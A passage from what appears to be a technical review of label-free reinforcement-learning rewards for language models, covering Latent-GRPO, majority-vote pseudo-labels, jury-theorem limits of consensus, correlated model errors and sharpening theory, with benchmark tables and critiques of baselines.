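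| Training data | Model | GPT-4o judge | Latent-GRPO | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 53.52% | 61.25% | 1.78× |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 64.20% | 73.88% | 2.10× |
| GSM8K | Llama3.2-3B | 71.34% | 78.62% | 2.17× |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.94% | 58.47% | 1.70× |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 65.77% | 78.51% | 1.98× |
| MATH | Qwen3-4B | 77.44% | 77.53% | 2.18× |
| MATH | Llama3.2-3B | 43.12% | 52.45% | 2.13× |
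| Open-Platypus | Qwen3-0.6B | 34.45% | 40.56% | 1.80× |
| Open-Platypus | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.69% | 64.82% | 2.11× |
| Open-Platypus | Qwen3-4B | 65.21% | 78.06% | 2.16× |
| Open-Platypus | Llama3.2-3B | 61.88% | 73.12% | 2.10× |

Qwen3-4B trained with Latent-GRPO reached 82.34% accuracy on GSM8K, and one pass through the data took 658 minutes. Training with the judge took more than twice as long, while training with the rule-based checker was slightly faster. The time saved therefore comes from dropping the judge rather than from using the geometry of the hidden states, and a majority vote should save about as much.

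The judge added 754 minutes to the 4B model's pass. Its limit of two queries a second accounts for only about 133 of those minutes, the time needed to score 16,000 rollouts at that rate. The rest probably came from waiting one to two minutes for each call. A judge running on local hardware could avoid much of this wait.

More surprisingly, a reward computed without the correct answers led to higher accuracy than both the judge and, on GSM8K, the answer key at every model size. Zhang, Ma and colleagues credit the richer signal from continuous rewards and the absence of judging errors. The absence of judging errors can't explain the lead over the answer key, and some of the baselines look too low. With rule-based rewards, Qwen3-1.7B scored only 42.14% on MATH, while *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) lists 71.16% for the same model, apparently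 without further training. If training with rule-based rewards really lowered the model's score by 29 points, something probably went wrong in that run, such as a checker that rejected correct answers.

Scores from other teams also make it hard to tell how much Latent-GRPO improved the models. The table sets its results beside those MATH scores and beside the GSM8K scores that *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for the pretrained models, before instruction tuning:

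| Test and training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, apparently no further training | 49.70% | 71.16% | 82.68% |
| MATH, Latent-GRPO | 58.47% | 78.51% | 77.53% |
| GSM8K, pretrained only | 59.59% | 75.44% | 87.79% |
| GSM8K, Latent-GRPO | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |

After Latent-GRPO, the 4B model scored about 5 points below these reference scores on both tests. Differences in prompts, output limits and test questions could explain gaps of this size, so the gaps don't prove that training made the model worse. But if the judge-trained model was worse than an untrained one, beating it is weaker evidence for Latent-GRPO.

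The main comparison also lacks a majority-vote reward, although voting works on both GSM8K and MATH. Without that baseline, the results can't show whether a reward based on hidden states is better than one based on counting answers.

### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested different ways to score the vectors and different choices of hidden states on GSM8K. Besides the plain mean, they tried k-means and eigenvector centrality for scoring. K-means sorts the rollouts into two clusters and measures distance to the centre of one. Eigenvector centrality scores a rollout highly if it resembles other high-scoring rollouts.

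| Variant | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean as the centre | 57.12% | 68.45% | 77.89% |
| K-means with two clusters | 58.85% | 70.12% | 79.23% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 59.43% | 71.56% | 80.56% |
| IRCE, hidden states averaged over all tokens | 58.74% | 71.05% | 79.45% |
| IRCE, hidden states averaged over key tokens | 57.12% | 69.88% | 78.12% |
| IRCE, last hidden state only | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |

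IRCE beat the plain mean by 4.1 to 5.4 points. If each score comes from the 1,000 validation problems, its standard error is up to about 1.5 points, so one such gap could be partly luck, but three in the same direction are more convincing. The plain mean itself beat the judge by 3.6 points on the smallest model and 4.3 on the 1.7B model, so robust estimation accounts for only about half of IRCE's lead over the judge.

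The differences in training time are weak evidence about the methods. The smallest model took 452 minutes to train with the plain mean and 431 with IRCE, even though IRCE starts by computing the plain mean. The extra 21 minutes must come from something other than the reward calculation, such as longer rollouts.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute the last token's advantage to the correctness of the reasoning becoming concentrated there. A simpler possibility is that the last hidden state reflects the answer the model has just written, which would make the reward a soft vote. It may also reflect whether the rollout ended properly, since one that hit the length limit would stop mid-sentence. Comparing distances among rollouts that finished and gave the same answer would help distinguish these explanations.

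### Performance on other tests

Training on one kind of problem can damage other abilities. To check for this, Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained on a mixture of reasoning data and tested the models on AIME, MATH-500, MMLU and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Model | Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None (before training) | 10.7 | 15.1 | 77.6 | 52.8 | 41.5 |
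| 0.6B | Judge | 9.4 | 11.7 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| 0.6B | Latent-GRPO | 10.6 | 19.2 | 67.3 | 49.9 | 39.2 |
| 1.7B | None (before training) | 48.3 | 36.8 | 93.4 | 62.6 | 54.5 |
| 1.7B | Judge | 48.1 | 33.8 | 90.6 | 67.6 | 67.4 |
| 1.7B | Latent-GRPO | 44.6 | 35.4 | 91.2 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| 4B | None (before training) | 73.8 | 65.6 | 97.0 | 83.7 | 72.6 |
| 4B | Judge | 72.9 | 63.3 | 96.4 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
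| 4B | Latent-GRPO | 74.6 | 66.7 | 97.5 | 88.5 | 82.3 |

Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that Latent-GRPO preserves or improves general abilities. The smallest model is an exception, since its scores fell on MATH-500 (from 77.6 to 67.3), MMLU and BBH.

That fall may not be real, because the scores before training appear to come from a different set-up. The AIME and MATH-500 figures match those in *Qwen3 Technical Report* for thinking mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. The Qwen team allowed outputs of at least 32,768 tokens, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a maximum sequence length of 8,192. With thinking switched off, the smallest model scores 55.2 on MATH-500 in the Qwen report. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) gives it 62.4. A score of 67.3 would be a gain over either figure.

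The apparent gains on MMLU and BBH have the same problem. For the two smaller models, the scores before training match those of the pretrained versions, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions. Much of the 1.7B model's rise from 54.5 to 68.7 on BBH may therefore come from the Qwen team's earlier instruction tuning. The 4B model's MMLU score of 83.7 matches the Qwen report's figure for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. The report lists 73.0 for the pretrained 4B model on MMLU itself.

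The comparison with the judge is more reliable, because Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained both sets of models. Averaged over the five tests, Latent-GRPO led by 1.2 points on the smallest model, 0.1 on the 1.7B model and 1.9 on the 4B model. Most of its leads on the training datasets were much larger. The results also don't show how the method would do on summaries or essays, where a vote is impossible and a reward from hidden states would be most useful. Zhang, Ma and colleagues leave open-ended generation and models with 70 billion or more parameters to future work.

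### Later rewards from hidden states

Some later methods also compute rewards from a model's internal states, but use labelled examples to learn which states are good. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) trains a small network on sequences of internal vectors, with each sequence labelled by whether the final answer was correct. The network estimates the chance that a line of reasoning is correct, and the method uses these estimates to guide the model at inference time, without training it further.

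The method in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) is closer to Latent-GRPO because its scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Its reward model has about 46 million parameters and reads hidden states and attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It first learns from examples of good and bad reasoning. The paper argues for looking inside the model because different internal processes can produce indistinguishable text, and any reward computed from the text alone would score them the same.

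Both methods learn from labels, so they lose the main advantage of a consensus reward, which is that it doesn't need them. But they can score a correct rollout highly even when every other rollout in its group is wrong, which a centroid computed from the group can't do.

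## When is the consensus correct?

A vote among rollouts usually returns the policy's most likely answer, so it is correct when that answer is correct. More rollouts make the result less variable but do not change which answer is most likely.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two options, one of them correct, and has two premises. The voters must be competent, meaning that each is right with a probability above one half. They must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these premises, larger groups are right more often, and the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority worse:

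| Chance that each voter is right | 1 voter | 5 voters | 65 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 83.7% | 99.96% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 31.7% | 5.1% |

Rollouts satisfy the independence premise in one sense. The software draws each one separately from the same distribution, so for a given prompt and set of weights, one rollout's answer doesn't influence another's. But 65 rollouts all come from one model, so they lack the different backgrounds that 65 jurors would bring. Sampling more rollouts only gives a better estimate of that model's distribution, and in particular of its mode, the most probable answer.

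Competence therefore has to hold on each question separately. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly on average. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, so a vote of 65 rollouts raises its accuracy to 94.9%. The second always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, so its vote scores 60% however many rollouts it uses. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and the second model is an example. Its rollouts are competent on average across all questions, but they are not independent because they fail on the same ones. They are independent if we consider a single question at a time, but then they are not competent on 40% of questions.

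The vote count doesn't show whether the voters are usually right or usually wrong. Goodin observes that in an election, a split of 60% to 40% is as consistent with voters who are right 40% of the time as with voters who are right 60% of the time.

### Many possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can be right even though most rollouts are wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality votes among many options, where the correct answer only has to be more likely than each wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and 40 different wrong answers 2% of the time each. Among 65 rollouts, about 13 will be correct and each wrong answer will get one or two votes, so the correct answer wins more than 99% of the time. But if 25% of rollouts give the same wrong answer, the correct answer usually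 loses, and it loses more reliably as the number of rollouts grows.

In practice a correct minority seldom wins. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from eight open models or model settings on five benchmarks. On problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct, the most common answer was correct 14.4% of the time for models without long reasoning and 9.8% of the time for models with it. (These problems include some with no correct sample at all, and the difference between the two kinds of model could be chance.)

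Minorities lose so often because wrong answers tend to coincide. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. He tested two Qwen3 models with thinking mode off ("direct") and on ("reasoning"), so each comparison uses the same weights:

| Benchmark | 8B, direct | 8B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
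| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, has three wrong options per question, so two wrong answers would match a third of the time if errors were spread evenly. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to nine wrong options, they would match about a ninth of the time. The actual rates are far higher. Self-consistency relies on the hypothesis that mistaken lines of reasoning reach different answers, which holds fairly well for AIME but poorly for multiple-choice questions.

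Reasoning made errors more alike in all ten comparisons, but it also made them rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. A model that reasons well therefore gives wrong majorities on fewer questions, but drawing more samples is less likely to correct the ones that remain.

### Bias and variation in a vote

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates the two ways in which a vote can go wrong. For a given prompt, let $B$ be 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is the population-majority bias. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote of $m$ rollouts returns something other than the most probable answer, which the paper calls finite-rollout variation. If only two answers are possible, the chance $U$ that the pseudo-label is wrong is

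$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

When the most probable answer is correct, the vote is wrong only if it selects a different answer, so $U = V$. When the most probable answer is wrong, the vote has to select a different one to be correct, so $U = 1 - V$.

Let $\rho$ be the chance that a single rollout is correct. If $\rho$ is above one half, the vote can miss the mode only if the share of correct rollouts falls short of its expected value by at least $\rho - \frac{1}{2}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value, then gives

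$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

The same bound holds by symmetry when $\rho$ is below one half. The table works it out for 65 rollouts, an odd number that rules out ties:

| $\rho$ | $B$ | Bound on $V$ | Exact $V$ | Exact $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.0055 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.051 | 0.949 |

The bound is about fifteen times too high at 0.7 and five times too high at 0.6. It is useless near one half. At 0.51 it gives 0.987, but $V$ is about 0.44 and can never exceed one half with an odd number of rollouts. Still, $V$ does shrink exponentially with $m$, as the bound implies. As the groups grow, the share of wrong pseudo-labels across all prompts approaches the share of prompts on which the mode is wrong.

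Most mathematics problems have many possible answers, which changes the analysis. $B$ then depends on whether any wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, so $\rho$ can be well below one half without any bias. When $B = 1$, a vote that misses the mode may land on another wrong answer, so $U$ is at least $1 - V$ instead of equal to it. The variation depends on how far the mode is ahead of its rivals. If the answers have probabilities $p_1 > p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \dots$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

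$$V \le \sum_{j \ge 2} \exp\left(-\frac{m (p_1 - p_j)^2}{2}\right)$$

This bound reduces to the earlier one when there are two answers, but it can be very loose when there are many. In the example with one correct answer at 20% and 40 wrong ones at 2% each, the bound is about 14, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. The true value is below 0.01.

### More cautious updates when votes are split

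Without outside information, a model cannot tell a wrong but decisive majority from a correct one. The paper therefore leaves bias alone and tries to limit the harm from variation, with PC-Dr.DPO, a prompt-conditional, distributionally robust form of direct preference optimization. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Sample 32 rollouts and compute $\kappa$, the share that gave the most common answer.
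2. Choose a pseudo-label and build eight pairs, each with a winner that gave this answer and a loser that gave another.
3. For each pair, compute $\nu$, the model's current preference for the winner over the loser. It is above one half if recent training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's.
4. Weight each pair in proportion to $\nu^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta = 2\kappa$.

A split vote gives a small $\beta$, which concentrates the weight on pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the pseudo-label. The model has less to learn from those pairs, so the update tends to be smaller. Suppose a prompt has two pairs, with $\nu$ equal to 0.8 and 0.4. If the vote is nearly unanimous, with $\kappa$ close to 1, the weights are about 0.59 and 0.41. If only a quarter of the rollouts agree, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20. The paper's upper bound on the size of the update is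 proportional to the weighted average of $1 - \nu$, which falls from 0.37 to 0.28.

This caution can take effect only after some gradient steps in an update have changed the policy. The reference for $\nu$ is the policy that generated the rollouts, so at the start of the update every pair has $\nu = 0.5$ and all the weights are equal, no matter how split the vote was.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods, including TTRL, in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. These were 18 wins, 4 ties and 2 cases in which every method collapsed. Many of the wins were small, with leads of 0.3 to 2.4 points on MATH-500. The largest leads came on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where other methods often made the model worse. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 39.5% before training, 10.9% after TTRL and 45.3% after PC-Dr.DPO.

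The ablation, on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gives some support to the adaptive $\beta$:

| Method | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 63.5 |
| TTRL | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| PC-Dr.DPO with constant $\beta$ | 42.0 | 72.3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO with pseudo-labels chosen by vote count | 44.6 | 71.4 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 45.8 | 73.3 |

AMC has only 83 problems, so the full method's lead over TTRL there amounts to less than one problem. Part of the gain also comes from a change to the vote. After the first step, the full method picks the answer whose rollouts gained the most total log-probability in the previous update, instead of counting answers.

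### Bias in averages and centroids

Averages have the same two sources of error. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be independent rollouts' numerical answers or embeddings, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (for vectors, the expected squared distance from $\mu$). Let $\theta$ be the correct value, or the embedding of an ideal output. The error of the sample average $\bar{x}$ splits into two parts:

$$\bar{x} - \theta = (\bar{x} - \mu) + (\mu - \theta)$$

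The first part averages to zero over repeated samples and the second is constant, so their product also averages to zero when we square the sum. The variance of an average of $m$ independent values is $\sigma^2 / m$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar{x} - \theta\|^2 = \|\mu - \theta\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The first term is the squared bias, and only the second shrinks with more rollouts. Suppose the correct value is 100 and the rollouts have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20. The root-mean-square error is 22.4 for one rollout, 11.2 for the average of 16 and 10.3 for the average of 64, and it never falls below 10. Unlike a vote, an average doesn't become less accurate as the group grows. A robust centre helps only if a few outliers cause the bias.

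The effect of the bias on a reward depends on the spread of the rollouts. If the answers follow a normal distribution, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 16 in this example. A rollout that answers exactly 100 is only 10 from the mean, so a reward based on distance still gives it a positive advantage, though smaller than the advantage for answering 110. If the mean were 130, the correct rollout would be 30 away and would get a negative advantage.

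Averaging over different models reduces only the part of their error they don't share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts cuts the expected squared error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

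### How well agreement predicts correctness

A model's answer is more likely to be correct when more of its samples agree on it, but the strength of this relationship varies greatly between tasks. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means agreement gives no information about correctness. For the two Qwen3 models, Althoubi found values from 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and from 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond, the value was only 0.61. Althoubi estimates that about half of Gemma's correct answers on that benchmark were lucky guesses, which no signal from the model could distinguish from errors, so even the best possible signal would reach only about 0.74.

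*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement among the samples and whether the majority answer was correct was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, but 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond. This difference is consistent with wrong answers matching less often on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

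High agreement was least informative for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, when prompted to reason step by step, had an error rate of 28% at the same level of agreement. The exact percentages may not carry over to newer models, because these are 2025 models without built-in reasoning. The participants also wrote their own prompts, and Ding notes that some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys.

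Agreement on a multiple-choice question can also reflect the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer was the same option by content in every order for only 35% of the questions. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but rollouts sampled with the options in one order can clearly agree for reasons unrelated to the content.

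Average accuracy can hide how often a vote makes things worse. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models and compared the expected accuracy of a single answer with that of the vote:

| Model | Single answer | Vote of 64 | Questions made worse by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

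Both results follow from the jury theorem. Voting pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0 or 1, so accuracy falls on the many questions where the correct answer isn't the most common one and rises on the others. The last column overstates the harm somewhat, because it counts a fall from 2% to 0% the same as a fall from 45% to 0%. The vote's accuracy matters more for a consensus reward, and at this accuracy over 60% of the pseudo-labels on this test would be wrong. Selecting the questions with the highest agreement wouldn't fix this, because in that group Qwen's majority was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

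Some errors produce no disagreement among samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives with greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 random samples. Training on majority votes can create more of these errors. In one TTRL-style run on AIME 2025, agreement rose towards 100% while the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong.

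Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly improved on plain voting. The weighted vote picked a different answer from the plain vote in only 1.5% of cases and was right in 56% of those.

For tasks where matching answers can't simply be counted, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, sampled up to 256 outputs per prompt, grouped their embeddings into clusters and returned the output nearest the centre of the largest cluster. The table compares the output chosen this way from 256 samples with one chosen at random. HumanEval is a programming test, and the summaries are scored by ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words with a human-written summary.

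| Task | Llama 3.1-8B, random | Llama 3.1-8B, central | Qwen3-8B, random | Qwen3-8B, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval | 66.0 | 70.1 | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 29.2 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

Central outputs were better on all three tasks, but only slightly on summaries, and the larger Qwen3-32B showed no improvement on summaries at all. This weakens the case for similarity rewards, because summarization is the only one of these tasks where neither a vote nor a program can check the result. However, ROUGE-1 may miss some improvement because it gives no credit for a good paraphrase.

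Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested distance from the overall centroid, without clusters, on MATH-500. With eight outputs per problem, a typical GRPO group size, Llama's output nearest the centroid was correct 60.1% of the time, a random one 52.8% and the farthest 42.8%. For Qwen, the figures were 86.2%, 84.5% and 81.2%. Distance from the centroid therefore predicts correctness even in small groups, but much more weakly for Qwen, the stronger model. In the clustering method, the last token's hidden state worked almost as well as a separate embedding model, which supports Latent-GRPO's use of that state.

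### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among several models used as voters is weaker evidence than it seems. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which is too few to rule out chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question on a multiple-choice test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

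The problem persists with free-form answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave MATH-500 problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that every model attempted. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2.3%. A few of the 17 may be faulty or badly graded, but on the rest, no vote among these models could have found the right answer.

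Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, whoever made them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge true and false claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

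$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1 - p_1)\,p_2(1 - p_2)}$$

If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, both would accept a false claim 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using classifiers on the models' internal states, this rises to 4.2%. At 0.26, their figure for models from different families, it is still 3.3%. Halving both error rates would help more than using different families, lowering the figure to 2.0% even at a correlation of 0.36.

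## What does training on consensus do to a model?

Researchers give two main accounts of how consensus training changes a model. He et al. consider one prompt at a time and conclude that training makes the model more likely to give the answer it already preferred, right or wrong, an effect they call sharpening. Wilson et al. consider the whole batch of prompts behind each update and conclude that the errors from wrong votes mostly cancel, so the update is close to the one gold rewards would have produced. Both accounts deal mainly with majority-vote rewards.

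### Sharpening on one prompt

He and colleagues start from the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the current probability of output $y$, $q(y)$ its probability after training and $r(y)$ its reward. Training should maximise

$$\sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, gives $q(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The best policy therefore multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Under a majority-vote reward, this factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for outputs with the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer has total probability $p$, its new probability is

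$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e$, so $p$ rises from 0.4 to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct. If it is, accuracy on this prompt rises from 40% to 93%. If the correct answer is instead one that starts at 30%, its probability falls to 18%, then 8%, then 3%.

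The result for repeated rounds also depends on measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy each time. Often the reference instead stays fixed at the policy before training, and then the best value of $p$ is 0.64 however long training lasts. This makes little practical difference, because the KL coefficients used in practice are far smaller than 1. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the best value of $p$ from the same start is indistinguishable from 1.

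### The convergence theorem

A real update moves only part of the way to this optimum, so He and colleagues state a theorem about many small updates. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer after $k$ updates. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that $p_{k+1} > p_k$ at every step. They conclude that $p_k$ converges to 1 and the gap $1 - p_k$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step.

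Improvement at every step isn't enough to establish either conclusion. In the sequence 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, each gain is half the last, so the values keep rising but never reach 0.6.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed share $\eta$ of the distance to the one-step optimum. Then $p_k$ does converge to 1, but the gap eventually shrinks by a factor of about

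$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

per step. This equals the stated rate only if $\eta = 1$, so that every update reaches its optimum. With $\beta = 1$, the stated factor is 0.37. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor is 0.94, and the gap takes about 11 steps to halve.

Experiments support the convergence better than the rate. He et al. trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer's share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50. On one of the problems, the gap to 100% shrank by about 12% per step between steps 20 and 50. Their default settings have no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), for which the stated rate implies convergence in a single step. In practice the speed must depend on other things, such as the learning rate.

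The assumption of a stable majority is also easier to meet with 1,024 rollouts than with eight. When the most common answer has only a 7% probability, a vote among eight rollouts will often pick a different one. Chance can therefore decide which answer becomes dominant early in training, and the theorem describes what happens after that.

According to the theorem, training changes only the final answer. The relative probabilities of rollouts that reach the majority answer stay the same, so the model should keep its variety of wording and method. In practice, training seems to reduce this variety too. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found much more overlap in wording after TTRL than before, although some of that overlap may come from more rollouts reaching the same answer.

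### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also tested whether training corrects wrong answers or only strengthens existing ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500, for 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

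These runs used a confidence reward, the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, instead of votes. A vote could have favoured a different answer on some problems. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct. In the two runs that ended well, it usually was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first.

A second experiment is harder to explain as sharpening. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, and again trained on each separately. The model became more confident in its errors on those problems, but it also began to answer two untrained problems correctly. However, these two test problems were a favourable choice. They were the two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so it was already close to solving them.

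The third experiment did use votes. He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. For training, they selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. The pseudo-label at each step was the majority answer among eight new rollouts. At a few early steps, this label was correct for one or two of the 32 problems, but after step 100 it was wrong for all of them. Agreement on the training problems still rose, as expected from sharpening, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 also rose.

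The formula for $p'$ can't explain these gains, because it treats each prompt as if it had its own policy. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems causes only local changes and leaves the model's general behaviour intact. That would explain why its scores on other problems didn't fall, but not why they rose.

In one extreme test, accuracy fell much further than it would have from sharpening alone. He et al. took a single vote on each of 1,024 prompts, then updated the model 1,024 times without voting again. The model came to agree completely with the original votes, but its scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 dropped to zero. A model that only gave its original majority answers would still have solved some of these problems.

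### Why one wrong label matters little in a batch

A model uses the same weights for every prompt. At each step, GRPO computes a gradient for each prompt, which is the direction to move the weights to make that prompt's rewarded rollouts more likely. It then adds these gradients together and makes one update. The model's output on each prompt therefore depends on the rewards for other prompts as well as its own.

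Wilson and colleagues measured the two parts. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they took a small step along one prompt's gradient and measured the change in that prompt's output. The change was only 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as when they followed a different prompt's gradient instead. In a batch of 64 or more, the other prompts therefore dominate. The table gives the share of the change in a prompt's output that came from its own gradient:

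| Model | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.8% | 3.4% | 0.38% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.7% | 25.7% | 0.83% | – |

In a large batch, a wrong pseudo-label has little effect on its own prompt. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the majority-vote update from Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of the 76 prompts they examined where the majority was wrong.

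What matters, then, is whether the errors from different prompts add up. Wilson and colleagues define the coherence $\rho$ of a set of vectors as their average pairwise alignment, which is close to the average cosine between them. If $B$ vectors have typical length $s$, the length of their sum satisfies

$$\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \right\|^2 = B s^2 \left(1 + (B-1)\rho\right)$$

The sum of 100 vectors of length 1 has length 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are unrelated ($\rho = 0$). In a batch this large, even a slight coherence of $\rho = 0.02$ raises the length to about 17.

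### Shrinkage and misdirection

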